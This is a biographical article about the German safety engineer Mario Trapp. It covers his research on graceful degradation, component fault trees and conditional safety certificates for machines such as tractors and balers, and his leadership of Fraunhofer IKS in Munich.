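# Mario Trapp: from safety engineering in Kaiserslautern to directing Fraunhofer IKS

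## Who is Mario Trapp, and what problem did his doctorate address?

Mario Trapp (born 1976) is a German computer scientist who works on the safety of software-controlled machines. He directs the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems IKS in Munich and holds the Chair of Engineering Resilient Cognitive Systems at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). The institute uses "cognitive system" to mean a technical device or machine that uses AI, and "resilience" to mean getting the most benefit from such a system while keeping it safe in uncertain and changing conditions.

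Trapp received his doctorate from TU Kaiserslautern in 2005 and joined the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering IESE, also in Kaiserslautern, the same year. He stayed there until 2017. In 2016 he completed his habilitation, the German post-doctoral qualification traditionally required for a professorship, at TU Kaiserslautern. He has led Fraunhofer IKS in Munich since January 2018 and has held his chair at the Technical University of Munich since June 2022. These dates come from Fraunhofer IKS's *Prof. Dr.-Ing. habil. Mario Trapp* and the Technical University of Munich's *Prof. Dr. Mario Trapp*, which agree where they overlap.

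The Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, Germany's organisation for applied research, runs several dozen institutes that work between universities and industry. They are funded partly by public money and partly by contracts with companies that want a method or a prototype for their own products. An institute therefore has an interest in showing that industry uses its results, which matters for some of the claims below.

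### Embedded systems and the case for their safety

An embedded system is a computer built into a machine. It reads sensors, computes a response and drives actuators such as motors and valves. According to Schneider, Schuele and Trapp's *Verifying the Adaptation Behavior of Embedded Systems* (2006), a modern car at the time contained about a hundred embedded systems, for tasks such as antilock braking, stability control and adaptive cruise control.

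Some of these computers can injure people when they fail. Before a manufacturer sells such a product, its engineers must argue, with evidence, that the risk of harm is acceptably low. They identify what could go wrong, trace each unwanted event back to the faults that could cause it, and show that the design prevents or contains those faults. Menkhaus and Andrich describe strict standards for this work, which fix the steps of development, the objectives, the reviews and the documents. Writing about machine learning, Fraunhofer IKS observes that many excellent ideas never reach the market because they lack a viable safety concept.

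Safety differs from reliability. In a position paper for the *1st Workshop on Model-driven Software Adaptation* (2007), Rasmus Adler, Daniel Schneider and Trapp described safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment, and reliability as the continuity of correct service. By these definitions, a car that does not start is safe but unreliable.

The simplest safe reaction to a fault is to switch the affected function off. *Model-Based Development of an Adaptive Vehicle Stability Control System* (Adler, Schaefer and Schuele, 2008) explained that this works badly for cars because one software component usually contributes to several functions that have to keep running. Duplicate hardware is usually too expensive for a mass product. It also may not help, because a driving situation that makes one sensor inaccurate gives a second sensor of the same type the same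 inaccurate reading.

Graceful degradation, or falling back to a reduced but still acceptable function, is the middle course. Safety standards such as ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 recommend it, according to Huning, Iyenghar and Pulvermueller in *A UML Profile for Automatic Code Generation of Optimistic Graceful Degradation Features*. It is also cheap, because it can use redundancy that a car already contains. Trapp, Adler and colleagues (2007) made this point to the car industry in *Runtime adaptation in safety-critical automotive systems*. For instance, a car's steering angle and speed give a fair idea of how fast it is turning, even without a sensor for that.

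The drawback is that the system changes its own configuration while it runs, which makes it much harder for engineers to produce evidence about it. In the worst case, the number of configurations grows exponentially with the number of components. Twenty components with three modes each allow about 3.5 billion combinations. Adler, Schaefer and colleagues (2007) pointed out in *From Model-Based Design to Formal Verification of Adaptive Embedded Systems* that checking every combination separately would still not be enough, because errors can also lie in the transitions between configurations.

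Adler, Schneider and Trapp argued in their position paper that most embedded systems were already adaptive, but that programmers had written the adaptation into the ordinary functional code without recognising it as such. A component would change its method and produce lower-quality output without notifying the components that relied on it. The resulting failures were hard to reconstruct, and their causes were even harder to find.

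### The papers before the thesis

Trapp studied "Technoinformatics" at TU Kaiserslautern, a course that, as its name suggests, combined computer science and engineering. The two earliest papers listed under his name in the bibliographic database csauthors.net are from 2002 and deal with how systems behave when parts of them fail.

In *Failure Behavior Analysis for Reliable Distributed Embedded Systems* (2002), Trapp, Bernd Schürmann and Torsten Tetteroo objected that the standard methods of failure analysis registered only whether a fault existed. These methods did not capture the many states between "working" and "broken" in a system that degrades gracefully. Trapp and his colleagues instead assigned a quality description to all the information in a system and tracked how that quality changed as the information moved from part to part. They modelled this flow with Petri nets, diagrams in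 which tokens move between places to represent changes of state. Large parts of the nets could be generated automatically from the existing system structure.

This is already the central idea of the doctorate, but applied to analysis, not yet to design, and to systems with what the three called "weak safety requirements". Their second paper that year, *Analyzing the Behavior of Embedded Systems Concerning Gracefull Degradation* (2002), covered the same subject. By March 2005, when Trapp, Schürmann and Philipp Wörz presented *Modellierung adaptiver eingebetteter Systeme* (2005) at a German software engineering conference in Essen, the topic had become modelling adaptive systems. The Petri nets did not last as a design notation, and in 2007 Trapp and his co-authors called specifying adaptation with them unintuitive for designing anything as complex as a car's stability program.

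### The thesis

In *Modeling the adaptation behavior of adaptive embedded systems*, Trapp (2005) started from the problem that engineers had no methodical way to specify what a system should change into, although software frameworks could already reconfigure it while it was running. Adapting one component usually means adapting others, and Trapp judged these dependencies very difficult to identify by hand. Schneider and colleagues, referring to the thesis, wrote that in real applications it is not unusual for a single sensor fault to set off a chain of adaptations affecting more than 80% of a system's services.

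His answer was to attach a quality description to the data that components exchange. Each component then has everything it needs to adapt at its own interface, so its developer does not have to know what has happened elsewhere. Schneider and colleagues illustrated the mechanism with a building where one service detects whether a room is occupied and another controls the lights.

A quality description has two levels: the mode identifies the method that produced a value, and attributes grade the value within that mode. For example, occupancy derived from a motion detector has the mode "motion" and an attribute, the reaction point *r*, which is 0 if the detector registers only movements of the body, 1 if it registers arms and legs, and 2 if it registers facial expressions.

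Each service has several configurations, which are alternative algorithms for the same job. Every configuration has a priority and a guard, which is a condition on the quality of the values at the service's interface. At runtime the service uses the highest-priority configuration whose guard is true. For occupancy detection the order is camera, transponder, motion detector, then "Off", whose guard is always true so the service always has a configuration to use.

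The active configuration also determines the quality description of the service's output, and this is how a change travels. If the camera fails, the occupancy value arrives at the light control marked "motion". A person sitting still may now go unnoticed, so the light control waits longer before switching off. Settings inside a configuration can depend on quality in the same way. One formula for the time without movement after which the occupancy service treats a room as empty is

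delay = round((2 − *r*) / 2 × 600),

which gives 450 for *r* = 0.5, 300 for *r* = 1 and no delay at all for a detector that registers facial expressions.

Quality information sometimes has to travel in the opposite direction to the data. For example, the light control sends a brightness value to the lamp, but a lamp with a broken dimmer has to report back that it can only switch on and off. The notation therefore separates required from provided quality at each connection, regardless of which side sends the data.

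Because the rules are executable, engineers can connect the component models and simulate, analyse and verify the behaviour of the whole system before anyone has programmed the actual functions. Designers can also centrally restrict how a group of components adapts, because sensible local choices may still produce a poor overall result.

The following chain of events in a car is an illustration, and a simplified one:

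1. The sensor for the yaw rate, the speed at which the car turns about its vertical axis, fails. The component that supplies the yaw rate switches to an estimate from steering angle and speed, and marks the value "estimated".
2. The guard of the stability controller's full mode requires a measured yaw rate. That guard is now false, so the controller drops to a simpler mode that corrects only large deviations, and it marks its brake requests "coarse".
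3. The brake component normally works with finely graded requests. On receiving "coarse" ones it changes to a mode that builds up brake pressure more gradually.
4. If the sensor recovers, the marks change back and the components return to their full modes in turn.

Adler, Schaefer and Schuele later built a real system on these principles in a remote-controlled car at one-fifth scale, and it coped better than the invented one. Losing the yaw sensor alone did not downgrade the stability function, because the estimates were good enough for it. Traction control did step down if the slip of the rear wheels could not be determined. It changed to a mode named "SlowStart", which needs only the driver's desired throttle value and very conservatively limits how fast the throttle may open. The car's software could also estimate yaw rate from lateral acceleration, and lateral acceleration from yaw rate.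 To prevent circular estimates, a guard on the first of these used the quality marks to reject any acceleration value that itself came from the yaw rate.

### The Bosch application

Trapp reported in the thesis abstract that the approach had been used in developing Robert Bosch GmbH's electronic stability program (ESP), which brakes individual wheels to keep a car from skidding. He wrote that Bosch had adopted the approach's "elementary concepts" in its ESP development process, and he cited this as support for its advantages over development without an explicit model. The abstract gives no figures for errors avoided or time saved.

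This is Trapp's own account. Schneider and colleagues repeated it a year later, adding that the ESP already reconfigured itself dynamically and that the modelling concepts were used to derive the abstract model its reconfiguration framework took as input. The contribution was therefore a way to work out the rules that an existing framework executed. But Trapp co-wrote that paper, and it relied on his earlier publications. Adler and colleagues, writing without Trapp in 2007, reported that industry and academia had applied the concepts successfully for several years, but they did not name Bosch, and Adler worked at Trapp's institute. None of these statements comes from Bosch, so the ESP application can be treated as plausible and specific but not independently confirmed.

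### What can be proved about adaptation

A computer can also check an explicit model of adaptation. The main technique is model checking, in which a program examines every state a system can reach and, if a required property fails, produces a sequence of steps that leads to the failure. Schneider and colleagues checked 23 such properties of their small building system in less than two seconds.

Adler, Ina Schaefer and others in Kaiserslautern applied this to larger systems. They defined the models in precise mathematical terms, with all components taking each step together, and separated the adaptation rules from the ordinary functions so that a checker could ignore the functions. The model car's software had 28 components, 70 configurations and roughly 5 × 10¹⁸ reachable states. Adler, Schaefer and Schuele checked five general properties on an ordinary PC of the time. In the formulas, *c*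 is a component's current configuration, A means "on every possible course of events", E "on at least one", G "always" and F "eventually".

| Property | Formula | Meaning | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liveness | AG(*c* = Off → EF *c* ≠ Off) | A component that has shut down can come back | 84.0 s |
| Reachability | AG(EF *c* = *k*, for every configuration *k*) | Every configuration remains reachable at all times | 63.8 s |
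| Safety | AG(*c* = *k*, for some configuration *k*) | The component is always in a defined configuration | 0.7 s |
| Persistence | EF EG *c* = *k*, for every configuration *k* | The component can remain in each configuration | 19.6 s |
| Stability | AG(G inputs constant → FG configurations constant) | If the inputs stop changing, the adaptation settles | 1,723 s |

("Safety" here is the logician's word for a bad state that never occurs, and is much narrower than safety from harm.)

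The checks found a design error. One method of estimating the yaw rate, from the front wheels, never stayed active for more than one cycle, because activating it caused changes elsewhere that immediately displaced it. Adler, Schaefer and Schuele thought this case might not be safety-critical, but an engineer looking at one component at a time would miss this kind of interaction.

Stability takes the most computation to check and is arguably the most important property. No central component controls the adaptation, so two components could keep triggering each other forever. The standard procedure had not finished checking the model car after an hour, and the figure in the table comes from a special method Adler and colleagues published in 2007. It deletes every transition in which an input changes and every transition from a state to itself, which leaves only adaptation under fixed conditions.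 The system is unstable if an endless path through the remaining transitions starts from any state it can reach, and stable otherwise. On a building system with about 1.5 × 10²⁰ reachable states, this method cut the check from 130 seconds to less than one.

Model checking still fails on very large models, so the group simplified them first, for example by replacing a range of numbers with "low" and "high". They proved that each simplification preserved the property being checked, using Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs written by a person. Isabelle/HOL can also prove properties directly, without enumerating states, but Adler and colleagues found this rather tedious.

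Trapp also co-wrote *Component-based modeling and verification of dynamic adaptation in safety-critical embedded systems* (2010) with Adler, Schaefer and Arnd Poetzsch-Heffter, published in *ACM Transactions on Embedded Computing Systems*. They dealt with the large number of configurations by grouping components into a larger one that exposes only a few. Five components with three modes each have 243 combinations, but if the group offers only "full", "reduced" and "off", for example, a designer at the next level has three cases to consider. The paper also provides a formal model of computation, so that critical requirements on the adaptation can still be formally verified.

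All of this concerns whether a system switches between its modes in an orderly way. Some of the checks related more closely to the driver's concerns. Adler, Schaefer and Schuele, for instance, verified that the component limiting the steering angle never shuts down while the steering signal and the steering servo are available. But a system can pass all these checks and still spend too much time in a mode that protects people poorly. In their 2007 position paper, Adler, Schneider and Trapp conceded that nobody had defined reliability for a gracefully degrading function, and they called probabilistic analysis indispensable, particularly for safety requirements. Adler, Marc Förster and Trapp had by then begun work on such an analysis. They translated the adaptation model into a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the combinations of faults that can cause it, and used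 the failure rates of sensors and actuators to calculate how likely each configuration was to become active.

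## What did he work on at Fraunhofer IESE?

According to Fraunhofer IKS, Trapp joined IESE as head of its department for safety-critical software and led its Embedded Systems division from 2009 to 2017. During those years he and his colleagues divided safety analysis into pieces that match the parts of a machine. They then moved some of these pieces into the machine, so its software could check during operation whether cooperating with another machine was safe.

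*Assuring Functional Safety in Open Systems of Systems* (Trapp, 2015) brings this work together. According to its title page, it is his habilitation thesis, accepted by the computer science department in Kaiserslautern and dated 1 June 2015. The publication list *Mario Trapp* puts it under 2016, the year he completed the habilitation. Trapp wrote that the research had led to more than fifty publications and six dissertations, so most of what follows is group work. TU Kaiserslautern appointed him adjunct professor in 2018, according to the Technical University of Munich.

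### Component fault trees

An ordinary fault tree combines faults through AND and OR gates. Its branches follow chains of causes rather than the machine's structure, so the faults of one component can appear in several places. An engineer who replaces that component has to find all those faults by hand and correct every safety document that relies on the tree. Trapp added that developers often do not realise that a small change affects safety, so they never tell the safety engineers.

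In a component fault tree, each component carries its own piece of the tree. Kaiser, Liggesmeyer and Mäckel introduced the technique in 2003, before Trapp worked on it. A piece relates the failures that can arrive at a component's inputs, and the faults that can arise inside it, to the failures that can leave its outputs. Trapp's example is a controller that calculates the current for an electric motor:

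current too high = supply signal arrives when it should not AND (calculation is faulty OR control input is already too high)

The design model of the machine records which output feeds which input, and the pieces join along these connections. If the manufacturer replaces the controller with one that has the same interface, only the controller's piece changes. The engineers still have to repeat the analysis of the whole machine, but they do not have to rewrite it. They can also convert the joined tree into an ordinary one and use analysis tools that certifiers already trust.

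Trapp's own contribution was to build the technique into the models that engineers use for design. Domis and Trapp (2008) integrated safety analyses into component-based design, and Domis and Trapp (2009) added a hierarchy, so that an analyst can treat a group of components as one. In 2010 Dominik Domis, Kai Höfig and Trapp published an algorithm that checks whether a detailed fault tree is consistent with the coarser one it refines. With Rasmus Adler and others, they also brought component fault trees into UML, a widely used notation for software design. Nobody can give an exact failure probability for software, so Marc Förster and Trapp's 2009 method used second-order probabilities, which express uncertainty about the probability itself.

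Two pieces fit together only if the analysts who wrote them mean the same thing by a failure. Trapp used a wheel-speed signal that is "too high" to show how easily their meanings can differ. The sensor may be broken, the software may have the wrong wheel diameter, or the wheel may be spinning. A sensor self-test catches only the first, and a spinning wheel is not a fault. If the supplier's analyst means a wrong diameter and the customer's analyst means a broken sensor, the joined tree is wrong although both pieces are correct. The group therefore had engineers define a specific list of failure types for each field of application.

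It is unclear how much of the joining was automatic at this stage. Trapp wrote in 2015 that software could use the design model to work out how failures spread. But Möhrle (2022), in a Kaiserslautern dissertation, described combining the pieces into one system-level tree as still a manual task, and automated it with machine-readable failure types. Perhaps the earlier tools followed the signal connections, but an engineer still had to match the failures. The technique reached industry. Siemens (2019) presented component fault trees as a way to reuse safety analyses, citing publications by Höfig, Kaiser, Domis and Adler.

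### Why a conventional certificate fails for open systems

Component fault trees still require somebody to assemble the machine and analyse the result. In an open system, separately built devices connect after they are sold, and nobody has analysed the combination.

Trapp and Schneider (2014) explained in *Safety Assurance of Open Adaptive Systems* that a conventional safety certificate normally covers one configuration, and even a single change requires a new certification. In aviation, verification and certification make up 60–70% of development costs, and recertifying an aircraft system after a small change can cost as much as the original certification or more. Certifying each part separately reduces the effort but still relies on an integrator, a company that sets the rules for its suppliers and has the whole system assessed, and an open system has no integrator. The safety standard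 IEC 61508 also requires engineers to consider every mode of operation of all the cooperating systems, which they cannot do for systems they do not know.

Trapp and Daniel Schneider considered two ways around this. One was to use a separate monitor, called a safety bag, to catch any dangerous behaviour, but they judged that such monitors had very limited effectiveness in practice. The other was to analyse every possible combination in advance, but the number of combinations grows too quickly, and some of the partners do not exist yet.

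The remaining option was to complete the assessment while the system is running. The computer scientist John Rushby had published on "just-in-time certification" in 2007, and Schneider and Trapp's first joint paper on safety models for running systems followed in 2009. Their workshop paper *Conditional safety certificates in open systems* (2010) introduced the certificates, with communication between cars as one motivation. A 2013 article in *ACM Transactions on Autonomous and Adaptive Systems* described the method in detail, and the Technical University of Munich lists it among Trapp's key publications.

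### How a conditional safety certificate works

A conditional safety certificate, or ConSert, is a machine-readable certificate that guarantees something about a device only if the other devices and the environment meet stated demands. Each guarantee or demand specifies a service, a safety property of that service, and an integrity level, which expresses how confident one can be that the property holds. For example, the service may be the acceleration commands that a farm implement sends to a tractor, and the property may be that no command deviates from the intended value by more than 0.5 m/s².

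A certificate with one fixed set of demands would rarely match the guarantees of an unfamiliar device, because nobody has coordinated the two. A ConSert therefore contains several variants, ranked by how good their guarantees are. If the partner device guarantees too little for one variant, a lower-ranked one may still apply.

Matching guarantees to demands is not enough, because two devices that are safe separately can be unsafe together. Trapp therefore described another kind of condition, called runtime evidence, which is a yes-or-no check that the software performs while it runs. Suppose a function uses two position signals so that one can replace the other. If both depend on the same satellite receiver, a single fault in it removes both. The software traces each signal back through every service it depends on, and the check fails if the two traces share an element.

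Each guarantee then becomes a logical function of *k* conditions,

*f*: {0, 1}*ᵏ* → {0, 1},

where an input is 1 if the demand is met or the evidence holds. The function consists of AND and OR gates, like a fault tree, but it describes what must go right.

Almost all the safety work still happens at design time. Engineers analyse the hazards, build the safety argument and define the variants. Safety experts, an independent organisation or an authorised body then examine every variant by hand. At runtime the software only determines which conditions hold and selects the best variant they support.

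### A baler and a tractor

The standard example is a round baler, which rolls hay or straw into bales behind a tractor. It can control the tractor's speed and steering if both machines follow ISOBUS, the communication standard for agricultural machinery. Schneider worked out part of such a baler's certificate in his doctoral thesis, *Conditional safety certification for open adaptive systems* (2014), and Trapp reproduced that part.

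The baler's best guarantee has level c on the agricultural scale of integrity levels. For one particular hazard, that the baler sets a standing tractor in motion, it offers the stricter level d. The condition is

best guarantee = *I* AND (*O* OR (*D*₁ AND *D*₂ AND *D*₃ AND *E*)).

*I* is a set of basic checks that every guarantee above the default requires. *D*₁, *D*₂ and *D*₃ are demands about the steering commands, the speed commands and the engagement of the power take-off, the shaft through which the tractor drives the baler. *E* is evidence that the function that prevents operation at a standstill is working. *O* is an alternative set of conditions, which Trapp left out of the example.

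When a farmer connects the baler to a tractor from another manufacturer, the evaluation runs as follows:

1. The baler's software evaluates *I*. Both machines must comply with ISOBUS, the baler must pass a self-check, and a test must show that the two can work together.
2. It compares its demands with the tractor's guarantees. The service and the safety property have to match, and the integrity level has to be high enough.
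3. It checks *E*. If all the conditions hold, the best guarantee applies.
4. The tractor's software checks this guarantee against its own demands, for example that the baler must prevent excessive acceleration commands. Only then does it let the baler control acceleration.
5. If a condition fails, the software tries the next variant. If none applies, only the default guarantee remains. It has no integrity level, so the farmer must not use the automatic control for anything safety-critical.

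The software repeats the evaluation whenever the combination of machines changes, and it can monitor some evidence continuously. If the standstill function fails during operation, the guarantee drops, and the machines can degrade gracefully or enter a safe state.

### What they tested and what they proposed

*Engineering conditional safety certificates for open adaptive systems* (2013) reported an evaluation in an industry project, a feasibility study in agriculture. Trapp wrote two years later that the group had successfully applied ConSerts in several projects with industry, and in 2018 he and Schneider added that some applications had involved independent certification bodies. These statements all come from the developers, and they are evidence that the method can be built and tried, but not that tractors in ordinary use rely on it or that it prevents accidents.

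Technical work on ConSerts continued. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024) cites a report on practical experience with running ConSerts on microcontrollers, local computers and cloud servers. That report is not in Trapp's publication list.

In his habilitation thesis Trapp treated certificates as the first step in a longer programme. In principle, engineers could move any product of safety engineering into the running system:

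| What moves into the running system | What its software could then do | State of the work in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety certificate | Choose among variants that experts have approved | ConSerts, tried in industry projects |
| Safety case, the full argument that a system is safe | Switch to another line of argument and repeat prepared tests | First concepts |
| Models for verification and validation | Create new tests after a change | Far from serious practical use, in Trapp's judgement |
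| Safety analysis, such as a fault tree | Recalculate dangerous combinations of faults | A method for systems with known configurations |
| Hazard analysis and risk assessment | Identify new hazards and set new safety goals | No significant results |

The approaches further down the table are more flexible, but Trapp expected them to have less chance of official acceptance. He called this a qualitative estimate, since there was no practical experience. He proposed combining the approaches. Every device would present a ConSert to the outside, whatever method its manufacturer used inside, and the more complex methods would be confined to small modules that needed them. In Munich, he returned to assessing risk at runtime.

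### Digital dependability identities and B-space

ConSerts apply when finished devices connect to each other. In *WAP: Digital Dependability Identities*, Schneider, Trapp and colleagues (2015) proposed a record that stays with a component for its whole life. This digital dependability identity contains the requirements on the component, the argument that it meets them, and the supporting evidence, in a form that computers can analyse. It covers dependability in general, but the paper works it out only for safety.

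The main addition is that identities can be used along the supply chain, before any device reaches the field. A supplier could generate an identity from its existing fault trees, hide the confidential details, and pass it to a customer who uses other tools. The need is great in the car industry, where a company may have to assure more than a thousand variants of a powertrain controller in a year. Schneider and colleagues described ConSerts as an "embryonic" version of the idea. The common data format, the tools for generating identities and the methods for evaluating them in the field were still under development. The research project DEIS then took up the concept, and *DEIS* (2021) gives the same two aims of more efficient safety arguments along the supply chain and certification at runtime.

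In 2018, Schneider and Trapp proposed B-space, an even broader framework of linked runtime models that cover several concerns at once, such as safety and performance, for one machine, a group of machines, or a whole industry. This would allow software to trade one concern against another. For example, a farm machine could work faster on flat, dry ground than on a wet slope, whereas a conventional design has to assume the wet slope everywhere. Schneider and Trapp acknowledged that no comprehensive implementation existed, and gave ConSerts as an example of something that would fit into one part of the framework.

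### Objections and replies

Trapp accepted that a ConSert can respond only to conditions its engineers foresaw. He called these "known unknowns", such as which of several anticipated kinds of tractor will turn up. He preferred this restriction because it leaves responsibility with human experts. It also takes a lot of work, since the experts have to assess every variant, including many that may never occur. For more flexible systems, he pointed to safety cases at runtime, which were still at an early stage.

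The manufacturers also need a common vocabulary. Trapp replied that devices cannot exchange data without agreed definitions of their services anyway, and that ISOBUS already provides these for agriculture. His reply is convincing for the names of services but less so for safety properties, because his own wheel-speed example shows how much a shared term can hide. Checks that involve several devices also require common protocols. He said that ConSerts cannot safely connect systems that follow different standards. So in 2018 he and Schneider limited their proposals to industries with common rules and left open how to connect devices from unrelated industries.

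Finally, certification bodies would have to accept that no human expert examines the finished combination. Trapp replied that the machine makes only a very small decision. It selects among variants that people have already approved, using a procedure that others can predict and reproduce. He contrasted this with artificial intelligence, which IEC 61508 prohibits for fault correction. He considered public trust in such a decision important but not a technical question, and set it aside. His reply is reasonable as far as the individual certificates go, but it depends more heavily on evidence from the runtime checks, which have to detect whatever the experts could not examine in advance.

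### Projects, companies and collaborators

Of the funded projects, the sources tie Trapp most clearly to SPES 2020, a German research programme on the model-based development of embedded systems. Höfig, Trapp, Zimmer and Peter Liggesmeyer wrote the safety chapter in its 2012 methodology book, which made component fault trees part of the programme's method. Trapp's industrial co-authors on the paper on dependability identities included Marc Zeller and Höfig, by then both at Siemens, and Eric Armengaud of the Austrian engineering company AVL List. Yiannis Papadopoulos of the University of Hull was also a co-author. Project slides from EMC2, titled *WP6*, also describe ConSerts and plans to extend them to security, but do not mention Trapp.

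The reference list of Trapp's habilitation thesis and his publication record show who worked with him on what:

| Collaborator | Work with Trapp |
|---|---|
| Schneider | Runtime safety models, ConSerts, dependability identities, B-space |
| Adler | Models of adaptation, probabilities of configurations, component fault trees in UML |
| Domis | Component fault trees and their place in design models |
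| Höfig | Consistency of fault trees, SPES 2020, dependability identities |
| Förster | Probabilities of configurations, fault trees with uncertain probabilities |
| Liggesmeyer | Identification of software hazards (with Denger, 2008), SPES 2020 |
| Kemmann | Models of safety requirements, a more formal method of hazard analysis |
| Zimmer | Checks that software can run safely on a given computer platform (2011), SPES 2020 |
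| Antonino | Templates and patterns for writing safety requirements (2015) |

Schneider contributed at least as much as Trapp to the work on open systems. He is the first author of their joint ConSert papers from 2010 to 2013, and Trapp later used the notation, the classification of runtime evidence and the baler example from Schneider's dissertation. Trapp's habilitation thesis placed ConSerts in a wider framework, alongside the modular fault trees and the adaptive systems he had worked on since his doctorate.

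## How did he come to lead Fraunhofer IKS and hold a chair in Munich?

Trapp left Fraunhofer IESE for Munich at the start of 2018. According to Fraunhofer IKS, he became acting executive director of Fraunhofer ESK, an institute for embedded systems and communication technologies, on 1 January and took the post permanently on 1 May 2019. ESK became the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems IKS on 1 December 2019. Trapp took up his university chair on 1 June 2022.

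### From ESK to IKS

ESK worked on the computers inside machines and on how machines exchange data. The project list in Fraunhofer IKS's *Sitemap* is undated, but several entries probably come from those years, such as using LTE mobile networks to make traffic safer, running factory controls in the cloud and connecting harvesters to the internet. Other entries concern adaptive software, including software for electric vehicles, so Trapp's subject was probably not new to the institute.

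Fraunhofer's *Reliability of complex intelligent systems* described the 2019 change as a shift from classical communication technology to the reliability of complex intelligent systems as a whole. The reason given was that networked functions in a car or a factory have to respond in time, be available and be safe, even when much is uncertain. Trapp called the reorientation "very fundamental" and the new institute its "logical consequence". He said the work was about comprehensive cognitive systems rather than an individual AI, and that these systems were moving far away from classical feedback control and from machines with simple inputs and outputs.

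For the opening ceremony on 3 December 2019, he argued in Fraunhofer IKS's *Fraunhofer expands research on safety aspects of artificial intelligence* that AI working well most of the time is not enough when lives depend on it, as in autonomous driving. He also expected the ability to combine intelligence with safety to decide the competition in many industries.

These reasons fit his earlier work but do not explain the timing. In October 2019 Bavaria's minister-president, Markus Söder, had announced a 360-million-euro programme to promote AI, according to the Technical University of Munich's *New institute opened for secure artificial intelligence*. An institute for communication technology would have had a weaker claim on that money. It is unclear whether the funding prompted the new focus or followed from it.

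### What Bavaria promised and what followed

The state government wanted IKS to be a central part of a new "Artificial Machine Intelligence" network, which would link basic and applied research. The partners were Munich's two universities and research institutions in seven Bavarian cities and regions, from Würzburg to Amberg-Weiden. Six new professorships, four of them at TUM, were to support the institute's work. According to Fraunhofer ESK's *Strengthening AI research for Bavaria*, the institute planned to grow to roughly 200 employees by 2025, with extensive state funding for five years.

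The initial funding was 20 million euros from the state and 20 million from the federal government, according to the Bavarian Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Bayerns Wirtschaftsminister eröffnet neues Fraunhofer-Institut* (2019). A little over a year after the founding, the ministry granted a further 20 million. Fraunhofer IKS planned to use the money for machine learning with little or incomplete training data, for safety proofs for AI-based systems, and to expand into medical technology, agriculture and logistics. Until then it had concentrated on autonomous driving and industrial production.

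In March 2024 the economics minister, Hubert Aiwanger, put total funding for the building and the institute at about 60 million euros, according to the Bavarian Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Grundsteinlegung für neues Fraunhofer Institut in Garching* (2024). The two state grants announced earlier add up to only 40 million. Either the ministry added a third grant, or Aiwanger's total includes the federal share. A third grant seems more likely, because he spoke of what "we" as the economics ministry were investing. In that case, public spending including the federal share came to at least 80 million euros.

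| Announced in 2019 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A building in Garching, finished in 2024 | Occupied on 4 May 2026, formally opened on 13 October 2026 |
| About 200 employees by 2025 | No current staff figure found |
| Six professorships, four of them at TUM | Trapp has held a TUM chair since 2022; no count of filled posts found |
| 20 million euros from Bavaria | About 60 million euros, as the ministry stated in 2024 |

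The building missed its original completion date of 2024. Söder attended the groundbreaking on 5 October 2022, but the building permit came only the following spring, and construction started on 17 April 2023, after two years of planning, according to Fraunhofer IKS (2026). Trapp and his guests laid the foundation stone on 13 March 2024. The move came about three years after construction started. At that pace, the builders would have had to start in 2021, when planning had only just begun, to finish in 2024.

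The institute now has TUM and two other Fraunhofer institutes, AISEC and IGCV, as close neighbours. Guests at the opening, including Aiwanger and the federal research minister, Dorothee Bär, saw demonstrations of AI agents, safe detection of people and objects, and quantum computing. In the press release from Fraunhofer IKS (2026), Trapp said that the institute sets standards worldwide from Garching and that leading technology companies come to it for answers. He made these claims as director in an opening-day speech, and the release contains no examples of such standards or companies.

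### The chair at the Technical University of Munich

A joint appointment gives one person a post at a research institute and a professorship at a university, and both institutions take part in the choice. For example, when Fraunhofer's ISIT institute needed a new head, an acting director took over until a joint committee of Fraunhofer and Kiel University could fill the post through a public call, as IVAM reported. The two posts can start together, as they did in 2026 when Wenke Weinreich became second director of a Fraunhofer institute for microsystems and took up a professorship in Dresden, according to the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft's *Fraunhofer IPMS Appoints Wenke Weinreich as Second Director* (2026).

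Trapp took up his chair at TUM three years after he began leading Fraunhofer IKS. When IKS opened, the ministry described the link to TUM as still "in preparation", and he was an adjunct professor in Kaiserslautern. TUM had announced four chairs that it would fill jointly with Fraunhofer. His Chair of Engineering Resilient Cognitive Systems fits that description and is probably one of them.

The university benefits from access to the Fraunhofer institute's resources and infrastructure. The Technical University of Munich offered this access in a May 2024 advertisement for a doctoral researcher, which described the chair as "still young" two years after Trapp's appointment. The post was for two years, with an option on two more. The successful applicant would work with IKS on a safety architecture for robots that use machine learning to detect objects.

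According to the Technical University of Munich, the chair pursues two lines of research. The first transfers parts of the engineer's work to the running system, so that it can adjust its requirements, structure and behaviour when its surroundings change. This continues the programme Trapp set out in his habilitation thesis, but aims at more autonomy than the pre-approved certificates allowed. The second uses AI to help engineers keep their design models up to date, because some products need safety assurance for hundreds of versions a year. The chair expects this to require symbolic methods, which work with explicit rules and models, since engineering offers too little data for brute-force training and the results must be fully transparent.

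Each summer, Trapp teaches the lecture course *Engineering Resilient Cognitive Systems (CIT 4230005)* at the Technical University of Munich. It covers resilience, the basics of safety engineering, the special problems of AI, and adaptive safety architectures. According to the course description, a lack of safety assurance, rather than machine learning, has kept autonomous vehicles from broad use. The two are hard to separate, since the reliance on machine learning is one reason such vehicles are difficult to assure.

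The Technical University of Munich also offers a *Practical Course* with Siemens. Students start from a workplace where a light barrier normally protects people working close to a robot. They have to replace the barrier with an object detector based on machine learning. Off-the-shelf models cannot meet the safety requirements, so the teams go through the whole process, from identifying hazards to designing an architecture around the detector. Siemens experts advise them and score their solutions in a competition, which does not count towards the grade.

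Trapp supervises doctoral students at the chair, at IKS and elsewhere. The Technical University of Munich's *Doctoral Students* lists Benedikt Rank, who works at the chair on architectures that let safety-critical systems adapt to be more useful, and Patrick Huber, at the university of applied sciences in Kempten, who is trying to improve the efficiency and robustness of AI systems that combine information. Both appear as Trapp's co-authors in the Technical University of Munich's *Kooperationen und Spitzenforschungsbereiche der letzten fünf Jahre*. Huber's August 2025 paper measures how neural networks perform on embedded computers. Another recent paper, by Shentu and Trapp, applies generative AI to fault trees, the subject of much of Trapp's work in Kaiserslautern.

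### Safetronic

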